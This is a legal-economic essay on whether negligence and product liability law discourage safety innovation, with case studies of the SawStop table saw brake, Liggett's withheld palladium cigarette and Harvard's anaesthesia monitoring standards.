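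If the *Frye* rule prevents an inventor from presenting evidence for an unproven method, a patient injured by the customary method will also find it hard to present that evidence. The rule makes it risky to use a new technique, but it also delays when courts require everyone else to use it.

The standard-raising argument predicts the third row, where the inventor pays nothing because her method costs no more than the old one. The stricter standard hurts an inventor only when the better precaution is expensive. A firm that departs from custom risks blame mainly when the new precaution *replaces* an old one. A tug with a radio still has a master watching the sky and the barometer, and no court would blame its owner for adding the radio. The fear of a stricter standard therefore applies to costly additions to existing care, while the fear of blame applies to substitutes for it.

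Some inventions are costly substitutes for existing precautions, such as a new braking system that replaces a cheaper one. Courts may distrust such an invention at first and later require its inventor to use it. In between, a firm that uses it pays for extra care but gets no legal credit. An inventor that means to use its precaution is therefore worse off if courts are slow to require it, since competitors continue to avoid the cost, while an inventor that would rather not use it is worse off if courts are quick to do so.

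### Henderson's reply

James Henderson, who helped write the Restatement's volume on product liability, thinks American tort law treats innovators rather well. In *Tort vs. Technology*, he first answers Parchomovsky and Stein by citing *The T.J. Hooper*, arguing that firms would have a much stronger reason to stay with old methods if following custom were a complete defence. He also doubts their suggestion that courts might exclude evidence of custom, because an innovator may need it to show how much safer its own approach is.

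Other rules protect innovators more directly. Courts do not treat selling new technology as an abnormally dangerous activity, so sellers do not face strict liability on that ground. Courts judge a design by the risks that were knowable when the manufacturer sold it. A plaintiff may argue that a product needed a marginal improvement, but generally cannot argue that the whole category is defective. In Henderson's example, a court might find a bicycle defective because its handlebars are too short, but not because it has two wheels instead of three.

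He accepts that medicine has been different and defends the difference, arguing that if custom discourages individual doctors from experimenting on their patients, risky new procedures are left to leaders of the profession at major medical centres. This is a reasonable answer for surgery, though it implies that deference to custom holds some innovators back.

Neither side measured how much innovation occurred. Parchomovsky and Stein rely on a hypothetical doctor, and Henderson describes his method as applying common sense to outward appearances. Henderson's reply shows that a firm can often sell a new product without ruinous liability. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about safety research, because a firm that owes no damages for unknowable risks doesn't reduce what it owes by making those risks knowable.

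### How fast courts have to be

Even courts that defer to custom eventually raise the standard, because custom changes. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant sued after the glass door of his bathtub shattered in 1976. Landlords who installed such doors had customarily used plastic or safety glass since at least 1965, and New York's highest court held that a jury could consider this custom as evidence of negligence. *Doctrinal Feedback* (Gibson 2008) describes a less desirable version of this process in medicine. Cautious doctors do more than the law requires, courts come to treat the extra care as normal, and doctors then have to do still more to feel safe. When the standard follows custom, a firm that invents a precaution faces little legal risk from it while it is the only user, but the risk grows if other firms adopt the technique, which gives the inventor a reason not to share it.

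Slow lawsuits protect firms less than they might seem to. Hand ruled more than four years after the barges sank, the Washington court over four years after Helling sued, and the New York court about six years after the door broke, but each court asked what the defendant should have done at the time of the injury. A tug owner who waited for the 1932 ruling before buying radios could already have been liable for barges lost in 1928. Firms therefore have to predict the date from which a court will consider a precaution reasonable, and judges can leave that date unclear. In 1932, Hand wrote that a good receiver could "now" be bought cheaply, though the relevant price was that of 1928.

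That date may come sooner for the inventor than for anyone else. The court in *Helling* noted that special knowledge can subject a defendant to a higher duty than its peers owe, although the two ophthalmologists in that case had no such knowledge. A firm that has developed a better precaution and left it unused can hardly argue that nobody knew of it. If the plaintiff obtains the firm's records, a court could hold the inventor to the new precaution while still excusing its competitors.

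The standard-raising argument therefore requires that courts act on the availability of a precaution before it becomes common, that plaintiffs can find out it was available, and that the inventor foresees both when deciding whether to do the research. It does not require courts to update the standard quickly for a whole trade. On Posner's view of custom, courts should be most willing to overrule a trade when its victims are strangers, which is also when an inventor can least expect its customers to pay for the improvement.

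## Table saws: an industry that declined a safer design

In 2000 Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer, offered the makers of table saws a device that stops the blade when it touches skin. None of the large manufacturers ended up with a licence. Gass later accused them of agreeing to refuse the device so that injured users could not cite one company's safer saw as evidence against the others. If he was right, fear of a stricter legal standard kept a working precaution off most saws for years. No court has decided whether he was right, and the manufacturers had other reasons to refuse.

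### The device and its price

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has estimated that these blades cause about 67,300 medically treated injuries a year, about 12% of them amputations. Gass's company, SawStop, included both estimates in its *Appendix* (2014), a collection of court papers from the antitrust suit it later brought against the manufacturers.

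The same papers explain how the device works. It puts a small electrical signal on the blade and monitors it. Wood conducts little electricity, so cutting it hardly changes the signal. A human body conducts far more, so the signal drops the moment a finger touches the blade. The device then sends a surge of current that burns through a thin wire holding back a spring. The spring pushes a block of aluminium or plastic into the teeth, which dig into it and jam. The force of the stop also pulls the blade below the table.

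A ten-inch blade typically stops within three thousandths of a second, about a hundred times faster than a person can react. By 2014 SawStop had listed more than 2,000 accidents on its saws, and said that over 95% left a nick that needed a plaster at most.

The user then has to replace the cartridge containing the block, spring and electronics. The device can also fire by mistake, particularly in wet or pressure-treated wood. It does not prevent kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back at the user.

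In 2003 Gass told a standards panel that the device would add less than 25% to the cost of an average saw, including his royalty. In 2010 he told a jury that it would add less than $150. The saw in that trial had sold for $179, so on the cheapest models the device could have raised the price by more than 80%.

The device may still have been worth the money. The CPSC put the cost of blade injuries at $2.36 billion a year, and SawStop estimated that Americans owned about 10 million table saws. That is $236 per saw each year, or $2,360 over ten years. On those figures, a $150 device passes the Hand formula if it prevents more than about 6% of the harm. The average overstates the benefit for a cheap saw that its owner uses a few weekends a year, and the $150 figure came from an inventor with an interest in the answer. Even so, the device seems able to prevent much more than 6% of the harm.

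### Talks that ended without a licence

Gass first showed the device publicly in August 2000, at a trade show in Atlanta, where he pushed a hot dog into a spinning blade. Several manufacturers opened talks. SawStop asked for a royalty of about 8% of a saw's wholesale price. Its original complaint describes what followed at four companies.

| Manufacturer | Terms discussed | How the talks ended, according to SawStop |
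|---|---|---|
| Bosch | SawStop sent a draft licence in September 2001 | Bosch broke off contact in November 2001 |
| Emerson | 3%, rising to 5% and 8% with sales | Talks ended in January 2002 |
| Ryobi | 3%, rising to 5% or 8% with sales | Ryobi signed in January 2002, SawStop asked for a correction, and Ryobi never sent one |
| Black & Decker | 1%, with SawStop covering Black & Decker against various risks | Talks ended in June 2002 |

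The royalty was a smaller expense than the hardware, and alone it seems too small to explain four failures. Even if the price of the $179 saw had risen to $329, 8% of its wholesale price would have been less than $27, and two of the companies had drafted or signed terms starting at 3%.

Several people at these companies also talked about lawsuits, if SawStop's account is accurate. Bosch's director of product safety said he lay awake wondering how he would defend injury claims now that the device existed. The president of Emerson's tool business complained that ignoring the device would lead to lawsuits, while adopting it meant a royalty that nobody wanted to pay. A lawyer who said he had defended Black & Decker advised Gass to call the device a prototype, because describing it as ready would put pressure on manufacturers.

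In February 2001, Daniel Lanier, who coordinated Black & Decker's defence against product liability suits, gave a talk to defence lawyers about keeping evidence of SawStop out of court. SawStop's vice-president, who was in the audience, understood him to mean that if no manufacturer adopted the device, all of them could argue that it was not viable and cite the lack of adopters as proof.

Manufacturers feared that adopting the device would lead to a stricter standard. If one large company had sold saws with the device, injured users could have cited them as proof that a safer design was feasible in claims over any saw without it, including the company's own older and cheaper models. Its competitors would have faced the same claims, which a company that could fit the device cheaply might have wanted. Declining the device therefore protected a company from these claims only if every other company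 declined it too.

### The meeting of October 2001

In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), SawStop alleged that representatives of at least eight table saw manufacturers met separately during the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, to decide how to respond to SawStop. They allegedly agreed that either all of them would adopt its safety device or none would, and then chose none. The Fourth Circuit had to assume that these claims were true because it was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead.

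The main witness was David Peot, a retired director of engineering at Ryobi, who testified in an injured user's suit in February 2010. He agreed that if one manufacturer developed a safer saw, competitors without one would be at a disadvantage in product liability cases. SawStop also reads his testimony as an admission that the companies wanted either all of them or none of them to take a licence.

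The part of the transcript in SawStop's own court papers is less clear. In it, Peot said that the manufacturers had formed a committee to develop the best possible way to avoid contact with the blade, and that under its rules, members were not to consider SawStop or anybody else's intellectual property. The trial judge in the antitrust case, who had read the testimony in context, thought it showed only that some companies had started a joint research project.

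Later evidence supports at least that much. The Fourth Circuit recounted in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) that members had voted at the 2001 meeting to pool their test data and build a finger-sensing system to rival SawStop's. They announced the joint venture publicly in December 2003. The vote is compatible with a secret agreement to refuse licences, but companies might also have voted this way if they expected to make something cheaper and avoid the royalty. Emerson told SawStop in September 2001 that it thought it could get around the patents.

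The manufacturers also had technical objections. Nobody had sold a saw with the device, and SawStop itself estimated that the industry might need until 2008 to fit it to every model. At least one person in the industry feared that users would rely on the device and stop using other safety features. Gass answered many of the objections in 2003, saying that he had redesigned the sensor to cope with wet wood and sealed the cartridge against sawdust. He found the argument about carelessness absurd because it would also justify taking seat belts out of cars.

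### A competitor's technology as the benchmark

With no licences, SawStop began making its own saws and delivered the first in August 2004. Eight months later Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor near Boston, was cutting wood on a Ryobi saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. His employer had bought the saw that year at a Home Depot for $179.

Osorio sued Ryobi for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use. In Massachusetts, such a warranty claim works much like strict product liability. Gass testified as Osorio's expert witness. In 2010 a jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, which the Sun Journal reported was six times what he had sought. The jurors also found him 35% at fault, which would have reduced his damages for negligence but did not affect the warranty claim.

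Ryobi appealed, arguing that nobody had shown a saw that was at once safe, light and cheap. A saw with the device would be bigger, heavier and more expensive, and the parties disputed whether such a small machine could absorb the force of stopping the blade. The First Circuit upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). Under Massachusetts law, jurors weigh the danger of a design against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer one, and no single drawback defeats the claim.

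Ryobi also argued that Osorio was really attacking a whole category of product, inexpensive portable saws, and that courts generally do not allow such claims. The judges replied that a plaintiff making that kind of claim offers no alternative design, but the jury in this case had heard hours of testimony about one.

The ruling weakened the defence that Lanier had outlined. The judges held that a plaintiff can win even if no manufacturer was using the safer design, and they rejected an industry group's argument that the best proof of feasibility is a product already on sale. The jurors had also heard that Ryobi was developing a flesh-sensing system with its competitors, which gave them another reason to believe that such a system was possible.

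*Osorio* is the clearest case so far of a court using one company's invention to condemn another company's product. But the case benefited the inventor, Gass. He had no cheap saws of his own to defend, and a stricter standard could bring him customers. Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) asked whether an inventor could now create a market for his product by testifying as an expert.

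Not every jury found against the manufacturer. *SawStop Table Saw Litigation* (Wheeler 2014) describes the case of Brandon Stollings, who lost several fingers when his Ryobi saw kicked back. A jury in Illinois found for Ryobi in August 2012, but a federal appeals court reversed the result the following year because Ryobi's lawyers had improperly suggested that the suit was part of a venture between Gass and Stollings's lawyer to force the company to take a licence. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would have judged the saw in a fair trial, but it does show that a manufacturer could not assume that every claim would end like *Osorio*.

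### The antitrust suit that came too late

SawStop sued nearly two dozen manufacturers and affiliates in February 2014. It claimed that they had boycotted its device, blocked a proposal to make it part of the industry's voluntary safety standard, and then rewritten the standard to burden SawStop. The trial judge dismissed all of the claims.

In 2015 the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim against some of the companies. The judges noted that none of these companies had taken a licence or otherwise used the technology, that they shared a motive, fear of product liability, and that the complaint gave a time, a place and names for the alleged agreement. This made the claim plausible, though the judges warned that it might not survive the next stage. They rejected both claims about the safety standard because they saw only ordinary participation in writing standards. One judge dissented in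 part, stressing how hard it is to get competitors to agree when separate negotiations may serve them better.

Once the evidence was in, the manufacturers won because SawStop had sued too late. An antitrust plaintiff has four years to sue. SawStop accepted that its injury dated from 2002 but argued that the companies had hidden their agreement until Peot testified in 2010. The Fourth Circuit unanimously rejected this argument in 2018. Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that saw makers were colluding, and a law firm had warned him in 2006 that he might be running out of time. The judges held that SawStop knew enough to sue by December 2003 at the latest, so its time ran out no later than 2007.

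The judges did not decide whether anybody had concealed a boycott, and no jury heard the claim. Their opinion at one point calls the manufacturers' public joint venture "colluding", which is easy to mistake for a finding against them. Reinhart, a law firm that defended some of the manufacturers, put the sum at stake at $200 million before the tripling that antitrust law allows.

### A federal rule, proposed and withdrawn

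A regulator could have required the device on every saw at once, which would have removed the risk of being the first manufacturer to adopt it. Gass first turned to the panel that wrote the industry's voluntary standard. In February 2003 he asked it to require that a saw cut no deeper than an eighth of an inch into a hand approaching the blade at one foot per second. He offered to license his patents for no more than 8% of the wholesale price if the panel agreed, and told its members that he would probably profit. Unocal, by contrast, kept quiet about its patent application while California's regulator wrote the gasoline standard. The panel did not adopt Gass's proposal.

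The CPSC received a petition for a mandatory rule the same year, but moved slowly. According to Torts Today (2011), the commissioners voted 5–0 on October 5, 2011, the day of the *Osorio* appeal ruling, to start making a rule. They published a proposal in May 2017. It would have required saws to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second (Federal Register, 2025). At that speed, a saw has roughly 3.5 thousandths of a second to get the blade out of the way. The proposal set a performance level and did not name any company's technology.

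Manufacturers objected that only SawStop's technology could meet the proposed standard, and some accused the company of refusing to license it or demanding unreasonable terms. SawStop responded in February 2024, a few months after the CPSC published a revised proposal, by promising to give one important patent to the public once a rule requiring such devices took effect. This would have made it easier to comply, but SawStop held many other patents, and the promise did not help manufacturers that wanted to add the device voluntarily.

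In August 2025, the CPSC announced that it was dropping its proposed table saw safety rule. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, objected to rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop by then belonged to a German company, and the agency later said that it had prevented a table saw monopoly. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* reported that consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty". The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, and any new federal requirement would have to start with a new one.

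### Liability against patents, price and demand

Fear of liability is most believable as an explanation for what manufacturers did from 2000 to 2002. Much of the evidence comes from SawStop, but it includes remarks attributed to people at several companies, a talk by Black & Decker's lawyer, and sworn testimony from a former Ryobi manager. The fear probably made manufacturers more reluctant to adopt the safer design, whether or not they ever agreed to act on that fear together.

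After the *Osorio* verdict in 2010, a manufacturer could lose in court for selling a saw without the device even though no big manufacturer used it, so holding out no longer offered much protection. If fear of liability had been the main obstacle, the verdict should have led to a rush of licences. JLC's *Table-Saw Lawsuit Rattles Power-Tool Industry*, written soon after the verdict, reported that mainstream manufacturers had neither licensed the device nor marketed one of their own, and there was no rush in the years that followed.

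The threat of liability was probably too small to make manufacturers adopt the device. SawStop estimated American sales at about 700,000 table saws a year. Adding the device at $150 a saw would cost up to $105 million a year, as much as 70 verdicts the size of Osorio's. Companies usually keep settlements confidential, so nobody outside the industry knows how much it paid, but the known verdicts total far less than that. If manufacturers had been required to pay for every injury, they would have faced a bill of $2.36 billion and had a strong incentive to adopt the device.

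Patents explain more of the delay in later years. In 2001 SawStop was eager to sell licences, and its terms look affordable. From 2004 it was also selling saws, so licensing would have strengthened its competitors. In 2016 Bosch brought out a saw that used a small gas charge to drop the blade when it touched skin. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found in 2017 that the saw infringed two patents and barred its import. The patents stopped Bosch even though it had already accepted the cost of a safer design and whatever risk that design posed to the rest of its range.

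For cheap saws, price would have been a serious obstacle under any liability rule. In early 2014, ten years after entering the market, SawStop listed three types of saw. None was a lightweight benchtop model like the one that injured Osorio, even though the inventor had no royalty to pay and good reason to prove his critics wrong.

Buyers could have overcome this obstacle by paying more, since a table saw mostly injures the person using it, but few seem to have been willing. Gass quoted a vice-president at one manufacturer as saying that "safety doesn't sell", and he blamed the public's ignorance of how often people get hurt. Osorio's accident suggests another reason, since his employer chose the saw. A contractor who buys a $179 model instead of a safer one at almost twice the price keeps the savings, while his worker bears much of the risk.

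Liability therefore probably explains part of the early refusal but little of the delay after *Osorio*, except that damages were too low to overcome the other obstacles. Liability may have had more influence on research before Gass appeared. The CPSC had called the manufacturers in about blade injuries in 1998, and according to SawStop's complaint, their association replied the next year that users should be educated and that the guards did not need to be redesigned. It planned to send safety videos to high-school teachers. The companies began joint work on sensing systems only after Gass, an outsider with no existing saws to defend in court, had shown them one that worked.

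## Safer cigarettes: a product held back by its own maker

The table saw manufacturers turned down an outsider's invention, but the American cigarette company Liggett developed a safer product itself. It spent more than twenty years and $15 million on the cigarette and patented it, then decided in 1978 or 1979 not to sell it in the United States. Its lawyers had warned that a safer cigarette would help smokers win lawsuits over ordinary ones.

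### The palladium cigarette

In 1953 researchers announced that they had produced cancerous tumours on mice by painting their skin with tar from cigarette smoke. Most of the industry dismissed the result as irrelevant to human lungs. Liggett secretly hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to repeat the experiment, and these mice developed tumours too. The aim, according to a 1954 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette* (1998), was to change cigarettes if they turned out to cause cancer.

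Liggett went on to test more than 200 additives. The best was a blend of magnesium nitrate and traces of palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters. Mixed with tobacco, it destroyed polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of compounds in the smoke. In skin-painting tests it reduced tumours by up to 100%. Liggett called the project XA.

The company had once held more than 20% of the American market, but its share had fallen below 3% by 1977, when it obtained its first XA patent. It badly needed a success, and it thought the new cigarette could quickly win another 2% of the market, or about 12 billion cigarettes. It bought so much palladium that some of the drums ended up in the basement of its patent lawyer, J. Bowen Ross, during a strike at its factory.

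### The lawyers' objections

The public learned about XA in 1988 from *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette companies with her husband in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. James Mold, who had led the XA project, was the main witness on it. According to *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005), Mold said Liggett feared that smokers would argue in court that spending $15 million to reduce tumours showed the company took the link with cancer seriously, and would ask why it had not sold the safer cigarette earlier. Mold also said that other tobacco companies had pressured Liggett.

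There is also evidence that the lawyers opposed the project from sources other than Mold, who might have resented its end. In a 1977 memo, Joseph Greer, general counsel of Liggett's tobacco division, argued that launching a brand based on the mouse tests would mean "enormous risks" in court, because Liggett had always attacked those tests when smokers sued. Greer had already ordered that a lawyer attend every XA meeting and that the law department collect all notes, so that Liggett could refuse to produce them in lawsuits.

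Ross recalled that Greer told officials to let an XA patent lapse by not paying a small fee. Greer relented when Ross warned that shareholders might sue. In October 1978, Mold was about to announce the results at a cancer congress in Buenos Aires. He said Greer telephoned and told him to cancel the press conference. Greer died in 1985, before Mold testified, so he never answered these accounts.

The evidence of pressure from competitors is weaker. Mold said that in 1981 Liggett's president, K.V. Dey, told him a Philip Morris executive had promised to retaliate if XA went on sale. Dey denied there were any threats. SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette* repeats an allegation that other companies threatened to cut Liggett off from the industry's jointly funded legal defence.

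Lawrence Meyer, formerly one of Liggett's outside lawyers, gave a second account of the pressure. A summary of his expected evidence, which his own lawyer filed in court in 1998, described competitors pressuring Greer. The Seattle Times' *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research* reported that he then testified about XA for the state of Washington, in a suit that Liggett had settled by agreeing to help the state against Liggett's larger rivals. According to notes that Ross took at the time, Meyer predicted that other companies would see XA as "a catastrophic event". The notes are good evidence that Liggett expected hostility but do not show that anyone threatened it.

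### What the courts decided

The Cipollones claimed, among other things, that the companies had sold defectively designed cigarettes instead of safer ones. The appeal ruling, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (Becker, 1990), states that they brought this claim in strict liability. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, dismissed it in April 1988. But he let jurors consider whether the companies had conspired to hide the dangers of smoking, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms’ Trial to Continue*.

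XA was an awkward basis for the design claim because Mrs Cipollone had switched from Liggett's brands to a competitor's in 1968, about ten years before XA was ready. Doctors diagnosed her cancer in 1981. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett's advertisements had promised that its cigarettes were safe. It also found that smokers had not received adequate warnings, but awarded nothing on that claim because it assigned her 80% of the responsibility. The appeals court set aside both results, so the case produced important testimony about XA but no finding that Liggett should have sold it.

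In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a much larger case, a civil racketeering suit that the federal government had brought against the industry. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. She described joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, and concluded that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents.

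Safer products were one of the exceptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler held the evidence did not establish that the companies had deliberately decided to keep less dangerous cigarettes off the market. She also held that Liggett was not liable. Her ruling supports the charge that the industry suppressed research, but the stories of threats against Liggett still rest on what Mold and Meyer said.

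Some of the companies may also have agreed informally not to do biological research in their own laboratories. Lawyers in another case asked Helmut Wakeham, a senior scientist at Philip Morris, about such a "gentleman's agreement." He admitted that he had written years earlier that "the liability suit situation" had kept the industry's scientists from contributing to the health question. Givelber thinks the companies apparently agreed not to produce a safer cigarette but often broke the agreement. R.J. Reynolds ran its own animal laboratory from 1965 to 1970, and Liggett tested on mice for decades.

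### Benchmark and admission

A safer cigarette could hurt its maker in court in two ways. Plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark to argue that every cigarette without palladium was needlessly dangerous, as they did with tug radios and Gass's saw. Selling it could also amount to an admission. If Liggett promoted XA as causing fewer tumours in mice, it would be conceding that the mouse tests were evidence of the risk to smokers, and therefore that its ordinary cigarettes probably caused cancer.

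Table saw makers had to worry only that a safer design would raise the standard of care, because nobody disputed that saws cut off fingers. Cigarette companies, however, were still denying in court that smoking caused disease, and a plaintiff had to prove that it did before a safer design mattered.

Most of the evidence about XA suggests that its maker held it back for fear of making an admission. That fear was the main point of Greer's memo, and Meyer's summary attributes it to competitors too, who worried that a safe cigarette would be "a direct or implied admission that all other cigarettes were unsafe". The same fear can stop research before it produces an invention. In 1966 a lawyer advised American Tobacco's scientists not to repeat the mouse experiments, because juries and Congress would treat the company's decision to run them as an admission that such tests were meaningful.

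The fear of setting a benchmark is easier to document for a later product. In 1988 R.J. Reynolds launched Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. The year before, a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the industry's leading defence firm, had complained that Premier undercut the position that "there is no alternative design for a cigarette as we know them". That position mattered because the Restatement did not treat cigarettes as defective merely for being dangerous, but Premier suggested that the danger could be avoided.

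A Reynolds lawyer described both fears to the sales force before the launch. He said plaintiffs' lawyers hoped to prove that the company could have sold Premier years earlier and saved lives. If that failed, he said, they would twist Reynolds's claims about Premier into admissions that other cigarettes were hazardous.

Evidence law offers some protection against both arguments. Courts often bar plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident (a "subsequent remedial measure") to prove earlier fault. But if the defendant disputes that a safer design was feasible, as the cigarette companies always did, plaintiffs may use the improvement to show that it was. Reynolds concluded in its own analysis that the rule gave it almost no protection.

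Neither fear quite matches the standard-raising argument, in which the inventor loses by having to pay for an expensive precaution. Liggett expected to make money from XA, and the legal risk came from cigarettes it had already sold. Its decline made this worse, because its market share had fallen from over 20% to under 3%, leaving it with far more past customers who might sue than current ones to protect. A newcomer with the same invention would have had no past sales to be sued over.

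Liggett tried to license the invention to other cigarette makers. Mold, Ross and another executive approached companies in France, Austria, Germany and Russia, but none accepted. Mold thought the effort was doomed because any buyer would ask why Liggett wasn't making such a good product itself. A firm that doesn't use its own technique for fear of making an admission may therefore find it hard even to license it, because its refusal makes other firms doubt the technique.

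### Why strict liability might not have helped

Strict liability would make the benchmark matter much less, because a company that pays for all the harm its product causes gains nothing by arguing that no safer design existed. American design-defect law was never that strict, but even pure strict liability would require a smoker to prove that cigarettes caused the illness. In 1980, a Reynolds lawyer told the company's marketing staff that most countries were moving to strict liability but that causation remained an issue. After Reynolds won a California case in 1985, interviews with jurors indicated that its lawyers had persuaded them that causation was unproven.

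Suppose that the cigarettes a company has already sold will cause harm of 1,000, and that its future sales will cause 200 with the old design or 100 with a safer one. The company is strictly liable, but smokers find causation so hard to prove that it expects to pay for only 2% of the harm. With the old design, it pays 2% of 1,200, or 24. If launching the safer design leads juries to believe more smokers, and the share rises to 5%, the company pays 5% of 1,100, or 55. It is 31 worse off, even though it has halved the harm from its future sales. Even a rise to 2.2% would cancel what the company saves in liability by reducing that harm.

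If courts already accepted that cigarettes cause cancer and made the company pay for all of the harm, the safer design would cut its liability from 1,200 to 1,100. Strict liability can therefore reward a safer product once courts accept that the old one is dangerous. While the danger is in dispute, a company with large past sales may do better to withhold its invention.

### Liggett's other reasons

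Liggett would have had trouble marketing XA even without lawsuits. It had to tell smokers that the cigarette was safer without making a health claim that would provoke the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The industry also feared that health claims would lead the Food and Drug Administration to regulate cigarettes, and that praising one brand as healthier would make smokers doubt the rest. Opponents of XA inside Liggett asked why it should take legal risks for a product it could not properly promote. Their argument is less convincing because Greer stopped the press conference in Buenos Aires, which was meant to avoid the marketing problem by letting journalists spread the news.

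Supply may have been another obstacle. Reynolds had worked on a palladium filter and said selling it would use up the world's palladium within a year. Mold disagreed, and carmakers' use of the metal in catalytic converters suggests he was right.

British companies provide a rough comparison, because the loser of a lawsuit in Britain pays the winner's costs and smokers there were much less likely to sue. British American Tobacco still denied that smoking had been shown to cause disease, which suggests that liability does not fully explain the industry's silence, although the company also sold cigarettes in the United States, where it could be sued. An internal paper of May 1980 proposed admitting that smoking probably harmed some heavy smokers, and attributed the company's failure to do so earlier to "the severe constraint of the American legal position".

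Reynolds's Premier cigarette is evidence that fear of liability did not always keep safer designs off the market. Reynolds launched it despite facing the same kind of lawsuits as Liggett. Its lawyers told the sales force not to call Premier safe or safer, and the company advertised a "cleaner" smoke instead. Smokers disliked the taste. Shipments ran 95% below projections, and Reynolds withdrew Premier after four months.

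### Would smokers have been safer?

XA did nothing to prevent heart disease or emphysema, and results on mouse skin do not prove a benefit to human lungs. Smokers might also have cancelled any benefit by the way they used it. They inhale low-tar cigarettes more deeply to get their usual nicotine, and the US National Cancer Institute concluded that such cigarettes do not reduce the health risks of smoking. A reputation for safety could also have kept some smokers from quitting, or attracted people who would otherwise never have started. The American Medical Association opposed Premier.

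Givelber guesses that tort law *improved* public health by discouraging companies from selling supposedly safe cigarettes. He may be right about advertising, since the companies would have used the same claims to sell low-tar brands that were no safer. His guess is weaker for XA itself, because palladium changed the chemistry of the smoke. Low-tar cigarettes failed because smokers inhaled harder to make up for the missing tar, but even a smoker who inhaled XA deeply might have taken in fewer of the compounds that caused tumours in mice.

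## Anaesthesia monitoring: a profession that raised its own standard

Liggett held back a safer product partly because smokers could have cited it in court. By contrast, in 1985 the anaesthetists at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals wrote minimum requirements for monitoring patients and called them a standard of care. The next year they published the standard in a medical journal, where any plaintiff's lawyer could read it, and their national society adopted similar rules within months. If negligence law made everyone wary of raising their own standard, we would expect these doctors to have kept the rules private or called them suggestions.

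### What the monitors detect

Patients under general anaesthesia often cannot breathe unaided, so a ventilator pushes gas into their lungs through a tube in the windpipe. The worst accidents happen when oxygen stops reaching the blood and nobody notices. The tube may have gone into the gullet, or a hose may have come off the ventilator. Brain damage or death can follow within minutes.

Doctors used to look for these problems mainly by watching the patient's colour and chest and listening to the lungs. Eichhorn, who chaired the committee that wrote the Harvard rules, recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that some glanced around about every five minutes, wrote down the vital signs and went back to a crossword.

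Two electronic devices came into wider use in the mid-1980s. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Since the lungs give off carbon dioxide and the stomach gives off very little, a capnograph quickly shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe.

Breathing accidents were also the most expensive. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) examined 1,541 malpractice claims against American anaesthetists and found that 34% involved breathing problems. In 85% of those claims, the patient died or suffered brain damage, and the median payment was $200,000.

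### The rules and the insurer behind them

Anaesthetists made up 3% of Harvard's medical faculty in the early 1980s but accounted for more than 12% of its malpractice payouts. The hospitals in effect insured themselves through a shared insurer, CRICO. Thomas Hornbein, who summarised the Harvard paper in *From the Literature* (1987), traced the rules to the insurer's questions about whether major accidents were preventable. A committee of anaesthetists reviewed past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of them.

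The department adopted its rules on March 25, 1985, and revised them that July, according to *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and keep a heart tracing on display. Ventilators needed an alarm for loose hoses. Doctors also had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, using methods they could choose from a list. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reported that the department had expected resistance and met none, and called the rules affordable in any setting.

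Eichhorn took the unpublished rules to a committee of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), which adopted its own version in October 1986. That version only "encouraged" oximetry and capnography. Eichhorn wrote soon afterwards that the committee had thought it impractical to require "very expensive" equipment and had worried about supply and reliability. One member, Ellison Pierce, expected that by the end of 1988 manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country. The ASA made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography later.

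This sequence gives some support to the standard-raising argument. The profession readily bound itself to inexpensive precautions but required expensive ones only once they were common. Many anaesthetists, perhaps most, were already doing much of what the 1986 rules required, so the rules mainly put pressure on the rest.

### Claims and premiums before and after

Eichhorn's 1989 retrospective study covered about a million relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. He concluded that the new monitoring would have prevented most of the serious accidents before the rules. Those accidents had produced 88% of the payouts. A later review found that catastrophic accidents had fallen more than fivefold, to almost none.

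*Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) used claims from 17 insurers, filed between 1974 and 1988. Anaesthetists reviewed 1,097 claims and judged that additional monitors could have prevented the injury in 31.5% of them. Those cases cost 11 times as much as the others. If that ratio describes average payments, the preventable cases accounted for about five-sixths of the money paid. The reviewers thought oximetry and capnography together could have prevented 93% of the preventable cases.

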